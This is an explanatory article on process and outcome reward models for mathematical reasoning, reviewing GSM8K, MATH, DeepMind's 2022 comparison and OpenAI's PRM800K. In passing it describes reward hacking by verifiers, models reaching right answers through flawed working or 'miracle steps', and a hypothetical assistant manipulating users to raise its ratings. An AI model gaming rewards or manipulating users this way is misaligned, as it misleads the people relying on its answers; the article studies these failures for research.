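# Process reward models: step-level feedback for mathematical reasoning and for agents

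## Scoring the steps of a solution instead of its answer

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's solution. Researchers first built PRMs for mathematics problems, where a solution runs over several lines and one mistake can invalidate every step after it. They have since extended the idea to agents, which are language models that browse the web, call software tools or write code over many turns. The usual alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether the final result was right and gives the whole solution one score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained the best-known PRM, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps.

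### Solutions written out in steps

A large language model usually does better on a multi-step problem if it writes out its intermediate reasoning steps before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls a series of such steps in ordinary language a chain of thought. In one of its examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt showed only questions and answers. When the prompt included a worked example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

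The generator is the language model that writes the solution. Researchers call it the policy when reinforcement learning is also training it. A generator picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can produce many different solutions to the same problem, some right and some wrong. A step is a unit of the solution that gets its own score. In mathematics, a step is usually one line, and Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to start each step on a new line so that a program could split the text. For an agent, a step is one action together with the reasoning before it.

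A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Such a step is called a trace error, and checking final answers cannot detect it. Wei and colleagues checked 50 solutions with correct answers by hand and found that only two had got there by coincidence, but the problems were easy. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of check on four problem sets with a newer generator from Alibaba's Qwen team. Wrong working behind right answers became more common as the problems got harder.

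### Two test sets: GSM8K and MATH

Much of the early evidence comes from two collections of problems. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 held back for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical one, Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver has to find Jeff's share.

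MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% by size alone.

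That forecast turned out to be wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) dates the first score above 90% on GSM8K to roughly three years after its release, and OpenAI's o1 solved MATH almost perfectly in December 2024. Scores on either dataset from 2021 to 2023 are therefore still useful for comparing two methods on the same generator, but they don't show what AI can do now.

A program can grade final answers in both GSM8K and MATH at almost no cost. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, and MATH solutions put the answer in a marked box where a program can find it and compare it with the reference. No equally simple program can grade the steps, so labeling them costs money.

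### A verifier that learns from final answers

A reward model scores the output of another model. For chatbots, developers usually train one on pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better reply. Training can be simpler in mathematics because an answer is right or wrong by itself. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the ideas behind the outcome reward model (ORM) originated with Cobbe and colleagues, who called their model a verifier.

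They first trained a generator briefly on the GSM8K training problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each of those problems, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict that label from the problem and the solution. At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each test problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. Choosing the solution that a reward model scores highest among N samples is called best-of-N.

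With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equate to a 30-fold increase in model size. They also compared a verifier that makes a single prediction at the end of the solution with one that makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). The token-by-token version was slower to train but performed better in the end. So even the original outcome-trained model produced scores partway through a solution, which causes a good deal of confusion later on.

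However, accuracy rose with the number of samples only up to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that received high scores, a mild case of reward hacking. They also suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly, because one much smaller than the generator did surprisingly well. Some of the training solutions labeled "correct" also had flawed reasoning.

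Any reward model also has a cheap competitor. In majority voting, one samples N solutions and keeps the most common final answer, with no reward model at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write the rule as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of the i-th solution, and the sum simply counts how often each answer $a$ occurs. They reason that sound solutions agree on the one right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong ones. With 40 samples per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K went from 56.5% to 74.4%. That is a large gain for no training and no labels, and a reward model that cannot beat it is hard to justify. Voting does need answers that a program can match with each other, though, so in this form it is no help with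 a proof or a long piece of code.

Voting and reward-model scoring can be combined. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted vote, in which each solution counts in proportion to its reward-model score and the answer with the largest total is chosen.

### Outcome and process reward models

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, compared ORMs and PRMs. Both models make a yes-or-no prediction after each step. The ORM's label for a step is whether the full solution reached the right final answer, while the PRM's label is whether the steps so far are correct. Training on answer labels is called outcome supervision, and training on step labels is called process supervision.

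The training objective can be identical. For a solution of K steps, let $p_i$ be the model's predicted probability of a positive label at step i, given the problem and everything up to that step, and let $y_i$ be the actual label, 1 or 0. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

which is small when the model puts high probability on the labels that actually occurred. In an ORM of this kind every $y_i$ in a solution has the same value, because it is a copy of the verdict on the final answer. In a PRM the values can change partway, typically from 1 to 0 at the first mistake. Everything that distinguishes the two therefore sits in the labels.

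Answer labels are free, but Lightman and colleagues give two reasons to pay people to write step labels. First, a step label locates the error, whereas a wrong final answer only shows that there is one somewhere. Second, process supervision directly rewards reasoning that a person has approved, which is also the basis of the safety argument for it. Conversely, answer-only grading can give full credit to a result however the model reached it, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) still criticizes mathematics benchmarks for this.

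### Two meanings of a step label

"A score for each step" leaves open what the score measures, and the literature uses the term PRM for two quite different things.

A correctness label records whether the reasoning up to and including a step is free of error, and someone who understands the mathematics can assign it without knowing how the solution ends. A success estimate is the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from that step. To measure it, one samples several completions from the step and calculates the share that reach the right answer. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the value of a state. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on these estimates, whatever its developers call it, has adopted the principles of a value model.

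The two conflict in this invented example. A generator must find x² + y², given that x + y = 7 and xy = 12, and it produces this solution.

1. The two numbers have sum 7 and product 12.
2. Since the sum and the product are whole numbers, x and y must be whole numbers.
3. The whole numbers with sum 7 and product 12 are 3 and 4.
4. So x² + y² = 9 + 16 = 25.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false. For example, two numbers with sum 7 and product 11 are not whole numbers. A careful human grader would mark step 2 as an error. The error does no harm here because the numbers happen to be whole, and a generator that continues from step 2 will find 3 and 4 nearly every time. If all eight continuations end at 25, step 2 gets a perfect success estimate of 1.0, even though the human grader marked it wrong.

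A correct step can also get a low success estimate. Suppose step 2 had been "y = 12/x, so x² + y² = x² + 144/x²." This is true but awkward to work with, and a weak generator might reach 25 in only two of eight continuations, for a success estimate of 0.25. A stronger generator might notice that squaring x + 12/x = 7 gives the answer in one more line, and succeed every time. A success estimate always depends on the generator, so it can change even when a competent grader would give the step the same correctness label.

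Rounding the estimate to yes or no makes it look like a correctness label, but it still measures the odds of finishing well. An ORM's score in the middle of a solution is also, loosely, an estimate of success, because its training label is how the solution ended. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* nonetheless recommends the name PRM for any model whose training loss uses a label per reasoning step, even when those labels come from continuations. That convention is convenient for programmers, but readers can't tell from the name alone whether a given PRM predicts a step's correctness or the chance of finishing well.

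Human labels do not purely judge whether a step is correct either. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", defined as a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before the correct solution could be reached. The second condition concerns what can follow the step, but it depends on whether a correct solution is still possible, not on how often a particular generator would find it, so the awkward but true step above would still pass.

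### From step scores to one solution score

Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest one, or take the score of the last step. *VersaPRM* (2025) also lists the average, which can hide an error when the scores measure correctness. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one near-certain error at 0.05 still average 0.90.

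The choice can change the winner. Take two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Solution B scores higher under the product rule, and solution A scores higher under the minimum. B has one step that looks doubtful, while A has four that are each slightly uncertain, and multiplying the step scores penalizes A's four small doubts more than B's single larger one.

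If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the steps before it were, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is free of error. Lightman and colleagues define their solution score this way. However, the product penalizes length. At 0.95 per step, a solution of 4 steps scores 0.81 and one of 20 steps scores 0.36, so a solution that writes out all its working scores lower than one that skips lines. Using the minimum step score avoids this penalty, but it treats one doubtful step and ten equally doubtful steps alike. The difference may be small in practice. When Lightman and colleagues selected among 1,860 solutions per problem, the product got 78.2% right and the minimum 77.6%, a gap of three problems on their 500-problem test.

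None of this applies to success estimates. Suppose a solution starts with an unusual idea and its estimates run 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0, while a rival stays at 0.5 throughout. The rival scores higher on both the product (0.06 against 0.05) and the minimum (0.5 against 0.2), even though the first solution is almost certainly right and the rival has only an even chance. The low early estimates reflected the difficulty of the remaining steps, which stopped mattering once the generator had completed them. Each estimate already accounts for the rest of the solution, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times.

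Zhang and colleagues made this argument and tested it with best-of-8 selection. For PRMs trained on success estimates, the last-step score did clearly better than the product or the minimum. For PRMs trained on judgments of correctness, whether from people or from another language model, it did worse than both. But at the last step, the only thing left to estimate is whether the answer is right, which is what an ORM predicts. Zhang and colleagues concede that using a PRM this way departs from its original purpose.

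## The first comparison: DeepMind's 2022 study of grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of answer labels and step labels on a natural-language task. Models trained on final answers alone got nearly as many problems right as models trained on human reasoning. However, more of their right answers came from reasoning with wrong steps, unless the training also used a learned reward model.

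### The design

All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and the main experiments used only GSM8K, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Uesato and colleagues made a prompted generator, which saw only five worked examples in its prompt, and a fine-tuned generator, which trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions. They count this fine-tuning as process-based because it shows the model every step of a good solution. They also use the term for methods that rely on human judgments of the model's own steps.

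The ORM was trained on 96 sampled solutions per training problem, about 680,000 in all. The PRM was trained on only 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems that the fine-tuned generator's majority vote got wrong. The annotators saw each problem's reference solution and marked only the first mistake in each sampled solution. This is still the convention, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows it because a step's correctness can become ambiguous once an earlier step is wrong.

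Because 1,560 solutions are few for a model of this size, Uesato and colleagues initialized the PRM with the weights of the finished ORM, then trained it further on the step labels. This shared starting point makes it harder to draw strong conclusions from a tie between the two.

At test time, the generator produced 96 solutions per problem. The system then chose one by majority voting or by the weighted vote described earlier, which Uesato and colleagues call reranking.

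Some of the generators also went through reinforcement learning, in the form of expert iteration. This alternates between a search for good solutions and ordinary training on what the search found, here for five rounds. The search took three forms:

- Against final answers, it sampled 96 solutions and kept ones with the right answer.
- Against the ORM, it sampled 96 solutions and kept the one with the highest score.
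- Against the PRM, it sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there until the solution was complete.

Uesato and colleagues chose the round with the lowest test-set error out of the five, so the final-answer figures for these models are probably slightly too good.

### Final-answer error

| Generator | Reinforcement learning against | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
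|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Prompted | Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Fine-tuned | None | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Fine-tuned | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Fine-tuned | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Fine-tuned | Final answers | Majority voting | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
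| Fine-tuned | Final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With the fine-tuned generator, final-answer error was 14.8% under ORM reranking and 14.1% under PRM reranking, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319. Training on human reasoning didn't improve accuracy much either. Under majority voting, the prompted generator trained with reinforcement learning on final answers had an error of 23.5%, against 22.3% for the generator fine-tuned on human solutions. The prompted generator needs one to four tokens of human-written label per problem, while the fine-tuned one needs hundreds.

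The reward models themselves mattered a good deal more. Either one cut the fine-tuned generator's error by about a third compared with majority voting.

Reinforcement learning against the PRM did no better than against the ORM (12.9% error versus 12.7%), and it did worse when the generator wrote only one solution per problem (34.4% versus 31.2%). Choosing one step at a time may be part of the reason. When Uesato and colleagues selected steps this way at test time, the error rose slightly, and in many of the failures all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake.

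Lightman and colleagues later put the near-tie down to the small amount of step supervision.

### Trace error

Uesato and colleagues define the trace error rate as the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They exclude solutions with a wrong answer because a program can already catch those. They had in mind cases such as a tutoring program that shows a pupil the right answer with a faulty explanation.

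One of their examples concerns Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The prompted generator, after reinforcement learning on final answers, correctly worked out 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12, which is the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, and most trace errors are less silly.

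For each of the ten systems in the table, two annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers. The prompted generator trained directly on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, even with ORM reranking. The systems that used process feedback or trained against a reward model ranged from 3.4% to 5.5%. Out of 100 test problems, the 12.4% system gives about 83 correct answers, ten of them with faulty working. The fine-tuned generator with PRM reranking gives about 86, three of them with faulty working.

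In Uesato and colleagues' table, the fine-tuned generator had a trace error of 3.7% after reinforcement learning on final answers, with ORM reranking. This contradicts their statement that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, the best being 12.4%. That figure is the best only among models trained directly on final answers without any training on human solutions. The difference between the two figures comes from the initial training on human reasoning, not the reward in reinforcement learning.

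Each range in the table runs from the share of solutions in which both annotators found an error to the share in which at least one did, and the main figure is the average of the two. The ranges are wide, and they are not confidence intervals. For the 12.4% system, the range is from about 2% to almost 23%. If we count only solutions in which both annotators found an error, this system did slightly better than the prompted generator trained against the ORM (2.1% against 2.6%), although its average is more than twice as high.

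Disagreement of this size means that the annotators did not share a clear idea of what counts as a wrong step when the answer is right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 when perfect, was only 0.34, compared with 0.915 for finding the first mistake in the training solutions. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains one clear mistake, while a fault in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. They print five randomly chosen trace errors and consider one of them correct because the annotator had objected to a blank line.

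I would trust the large contrasts in the table and ignore the small ones.

 

With 200 solutions per system, the sampling error is roughly five points either side of 12.4% and three either side of 3.5%, so chance does not explain the gap between them. It is unclear whether the gap would remain under a stricter definition of a wrong step, because the low ends of the ranges are all close to zero. The difference between PRM reranking (3.5%) and ORM reranking (4.4%) is about two solutions in 200, so it is no evidence that step labels reduced trace errors more than answer labels did. The generator fine-tuned on human solutions still had a trace error of 11.4% without a reward model to choose among its solutions.

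### Why the ORM's scores matched the step labels

The ORM was trained only on labels for final answers. Yet on 913 steps that annotators had judged, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

This follows partly from how answer labels work. Suppose a solution has five steps and goes wrong at the fourth. The answer label is "incorrect" for all five steps, while the step labels are "correct" for the first three and "incorrect" for the last two. A model that has read only the first three steps can't foresee the mistake, so it will reasonably predict success, which matches the step labels. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes the same flaw, saying that outcome-based evaluation is too pessimistic about early steps because a later error hides that they were correct.

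But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ORM also agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels at the last step, where there are no later steps to predict. There the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the working is wrong. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for the model to recognize a sound step than to compute the answer internally and check the solution against it. The drop in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% under ORM reranking fits this, since a model that checked only answers could not tell good working from bad among solutions with the same answer. But the last-step comparison uses only 162 solutions, and few of them can have had a right answer with wrong working.

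The same idea may explain why the prompted generator had a lower final-answer error when trained against the ORM (13.8%) than against the true final answers (16.6%). The ORM only approximates the check on the answer, but if its scores also favor sound steps, the generator learns from solutions that reach correct answers through sound reasoning.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing from this. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards sound steps. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

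A theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, rests on much the same premise. Let p be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and a sound solution beats that average by

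$$\alpha - \big[p\alpha + (1-p)\beta\big] = (1-p)(\alpha-\beta).$$

As long as α is greater than β, training that reinforces above-average solutions will make sound reasoning more common. If unsound reasoning reaches the answer just as often as sound reasoning, the training won't favor either.

Evidence on how strong this pressure is in practice is mixed. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on final answers, and the share of its right answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily, though many flawed solutions remained even on problems it almost always got right. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way, and the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% throughout. Both teams used a language model to judge the reasoning, so these shares are rough estimates.

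Memory is one way for β to get close to α. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model trained only on final answers. In some of its solutions, the correct result appeared abruptly after a muddled or failed derivation, which they call a miracle step. When the model had to answer without showing any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. Training only on final answers doesn't penalize bad reasoning when the model can recall the answer. Rewarding the reasoning as well, with a grading scheme written for each problem, cut miracle steps by 71%.

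Stronger models still make trace errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by three frontier models to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, instead counted answers reached by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula, which can happen even when every written step is true. They found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy science and mathematics problems, but in 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers to hard ones, depending on the model. The low rate of trace errors on GSM8K may therefore be due as much to the problems being easy as to their subject.

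### When each kind of feedback suits

Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Their example for outcome feedback is chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. For question answering they favor process feedback, because readers can hardly rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources. They also argue that process feedback gives a model less incentive to tamper with the measure of its success, but this claim can't be tested on GSM8K.

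The main difficulty is deciding when a check is "complete". *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive only if the designer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning, so the same final-answer check can be complete for a calculator but incomplete for a tutor. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has since become the standard way to train reasoning models, but *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that it works only for tasks a program can check, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

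## Lightman et al.: 800,000 human step labels on competition mathematics

Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues collected step labels for about 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH, and they built all their main models on GPT-4. At that scale, their PRM picked out right answers clearly more often than their ORM did, whereas the two kinds of model had nearly tied in 2022.

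Lightman et al. used one fixed generator to write all the solutions in the main experiment and never trained it against either reward model. They judged each reward model only by the final answers of the solutions it chose in best-of-N selection. Unlike Uesato et al., they did not count the wrong steps in the chosen solutions, so their results measure final-answer accuracy but not how often a correct answer came with faulty reasoning.

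### A generator that writes one step per line

Lightman and colleagues started with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token, without the later training on human preferences that turns such a model into a chatbot. They trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then used the resulting model as the starting point for the generator and the two reward models.

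To make the generator, Lightman et al. prompted the model with a few examples of the desired format and had it write solutions to MATH training problems. They discarded the solutions with wrong answers and trained the model on the rest for one epoch. This training was meant to teach the model to put each step on its own line, not to make it better at mathematics.

### What the labelers marked

A labeler saw a problem, one of the generator's solutions and the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues left out a worked reference solution to avoid biasing labelers toward one way of solving the problem. The labeler went through the steps in order, marked each one positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative.

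The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a neutral label indicates ambiguity, because the step may be subtly misleading or may be a technically valid but poor suggestion. In the appendix on labeling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and falls short of a positive label only because it makes no progress toward the solution. These definitions don't fit together well, because a subtly misleading step is neutral under the first but probably negative under the second.

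In practice, labelers seem to have worked with something close to the appendix's version. One solution in the released data tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Its first two steps restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeler marked both neutral. The third step incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeler marked it negative. The other 13 steps have no label. The labeling took a little under five minutes.

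Labelers were told to give a negative label to false statements, and also to any step that they would need pencil and paper to check or that led straight into an obvious dead end. A step in a direction that later failed could still get the top mark if a smart person might reasonably have tried it. These are correctness labels, in that labelers did not have to estimate how often the generator would finish from a given point, but "correct" here includes being sensible and easy to follow.

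Omissions are awkward to label this way. Suppose a solver factors x² + x = 0 as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0, and then answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true. Under the instructions, the error is in the last line, because that is where it first becomes certain that the solver has forgotten x = 0.

### Who the labelers were, and how OpenAI checked them

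Labeling the steps required people who could follow competition mathematics. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said the team ended up hiring many mathematics and physics PhD students, who wanted something like a teaching-assistant job that paid a bit more.

To qualify for the main phase, each candidate labeled 30 test solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect. Candidates had to agree with those marks at least 75% of the time. After that, 10 to 20 problems in each round served as hidden checks, and the team removed labelers whose quality fell too far. A 75% threshold still allows a fair amount of noise. Lightman and colleagues don't report how often two labelers agreed on the same solution, so one can't compare their labels with those from 2022 on agreement.

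### Ten rounds of convincing wrong answers

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labelers rated several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. This process was slow, the alternatives were repetitive, and solutions often had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. For the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance.

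Labeling random solutions would have wasted much of the budget on obvious blunders, which a reward model learns to spot early. So the second phase ran in ten rounds, each with the same four steps:

1. The generator writes N solutions to each problem.
2. The current PRM scores them.
3. Labelers get the solutions that scored highest among those with a wrong final answer.
4. The team retrains the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

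Lightman and colleagues call the solutions in step 3 "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. If the PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it must have scored at least one step incorrectly, and a labeler can identify which. Choosing solutions to label this way is a form of active learning.

In the first phase of data collection, 85.1% of the solutions reached the correct answer, compared with only 13.2% in the second. But 74.1% of the steps labeled in the second phase were still correct, because a solution can have many correct steps before its first mistake.

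The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed the quality-check labels and the cases a labeler could not finish, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, which they released as PRM800K.

MATH sets aside 7,500 problems for training. Lightman and colleagues worried about overfitting because they were labeling several solutions per problem, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set, which brought it to 12,000. They tested on the other 500, which they had picked at random. Those 500 problems, usually called MATH-500, have since become a separate benchmark.

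### Training the two reward models

The PRM reads a solution and, after the last token of each step, predicts that step's label as a single token. Training raises the probability of the human's label, as in ordinary next-token prediction. One pass over a finished solution scores all its steps. Lightman and colleagues count neutral as positive and multiply the step scores to get a score for the whole solution.

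Lightman et al. stopped labeling at the first error partly to be fair to the ORM. Step labels then carry the same information as an answer label when a solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong. Labels on later steps would have widened the PRM's advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. Stopping there also keeps the work for the two kinds of label about the same, since a person without an answer key can only judge a whole solution by looking for its first mistake.

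The ORM was trained using the method of Cobbe and colleagues, on 100 random solutions to each problem. Its prediction at the last token was the solution's score.

### Results on the 500 test problems

Lightman and colleagues had the generator write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They report that choosing the solution with the highest PRM score got 78.2% of the problems right, compared with 72.4% for the highest ORM score and 69.6% for majority voting.

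Each figure has a sampling error of nearly four points either way, so the ORM's 14-problem lead over plain voting may not be real. The PRM's 29-problem lead over the ORM probably is, especially since both chose from the same solutions. The PRM was also ahead at every number of samples N, and its lead grew as N increased. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8% in relative terms, which it equates to roughly eight times the training compute.

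Lightman and colleagues split the test set into five difficulty bands by how often the generator succeeded, and the PRM performed best in all of them. In the easiest band, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues had seen with their verifier. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same pool.

One of the hand-picked successes in Lightman et al. shows that a good scorer can find a correct answer that voting would miss. The problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator gets right about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, 1,860 solutions should include only about two correct ones, far too few to win a vote. The PRM gave its highest score to a correct derivation, a long chain of trigonometric identities ending in −√3.

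Combining the PRM's scores with voting did not noticeably help, and the choice of scoring rule hardly mattered either:

| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The results differ by at most four problems out of 500. The confusion over what "neutral" means therefore made little difference to this result, though it could matter to anyone who trains on PRM800K for another purpose.

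### The same solutions with different labels

The 78.2% and 72.4% results come from reward models trained on very different data. The PRM was trained on 75,000 solutions, mostly with wrong answers, chosen because they were convincing. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, over ten times as many in total. Lightman and colleagues used different data to make each model as good as they could. An ORM trained only on the PRM800K solutions would have seen mostly wrong answers, and adding those solutions to the ORM's random ones did not improve it. But because the two models differ in both their training solutions and their labels, part of the PRM's lead could come from how its solutions were chosen rather than from the step labels.

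Separating the two required training many reward models on controlled data, and human labels were too expensive for that. Lightman said the team could run the full process with GPT-4 only once. So they used the finished PRM instead of human labelers to supervise much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4.

A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. For each such dataset, Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on each of these labels:

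- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first step that it scored as wrong.
- **Whole-solution labels from the large PRM**, which were positive only if every step passed.
- **Final-answer labels** from the automatic check.

Only the labels differed. The large PRM tended to rate steps too favorably, so Lightman et al. counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

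Best-of-500 selection solved the most problems at every dataset size when the reward model was trained on step labels. Training on whole-solution labels from the large PRM ranked second, and training on final-answer labels ranked last.

This comparison splits the advantage of step labels into two parts. Final-answer labels reward solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and whole-solution labels from the large PRM mostly don't, so the difference between the reward models trained on them is roughly the harm done by rewarding bad reasoning. The whole-solution labels and step labels come from the same judge and differ only in whether they locate the mistake, so the better results from step labels are the paper's best evidence that locating the mistake helps.

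Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader. Their preference is reasonable if the question is what information a reward model learns from. But a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels should compare them with the final-answer check, which is free. Whole-solution labels of this sort already require a judge that can read the reasoning.

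False alarms may also have put the whole-solution labels at a disadvantage. Suppose the large PRM wrongly flags 2% of good steps. A correct solution of 20 steps then has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, which would change its whole label from correct to incorrect. The step-labeled version would still have the right label for every step before the alarm. The low 20% threshold would make false alarms more likely. This disadvantage can't explain the larger gap to the final-answer labels, because those never passed through the PRM.

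### How much active learning helped

Lightman and colleagues also used the small models to test their method of choosing solutions. They trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more per problem. In the training set for the next reward model, 80% of the solutions were convincing but had wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whatever their answer. The large PRM labeled this set.

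Lightman et al. compared the trend lines with and without this selection, and estimated that it reduced the number of labels needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 2.6. The model trained on the largest selected dataset did slightly worse than the trend. They attributed this to a lack of variety, since that dataset used 200 of the 1,000 candidates for each problem.

When Lightman et al. retrained the selector between rounds, which should have helped further, training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those with a fixed selector. The 2.6-fold figure therefore supports using a fixed selector to pick convincing wrong answers. But PRM800K was collected with ten rounds of retraining, and nobody has measured how much that retraining added.

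Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) later reduced the labeling needed with a different rule. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, they label a solution when the PRM is unsure about it. Their PRM has many small prediction heads on one shared network. It counts as unsure if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads disagree too much or their average prediction is not confident enough. Unlike the search for convincing wrong answers, this rule doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

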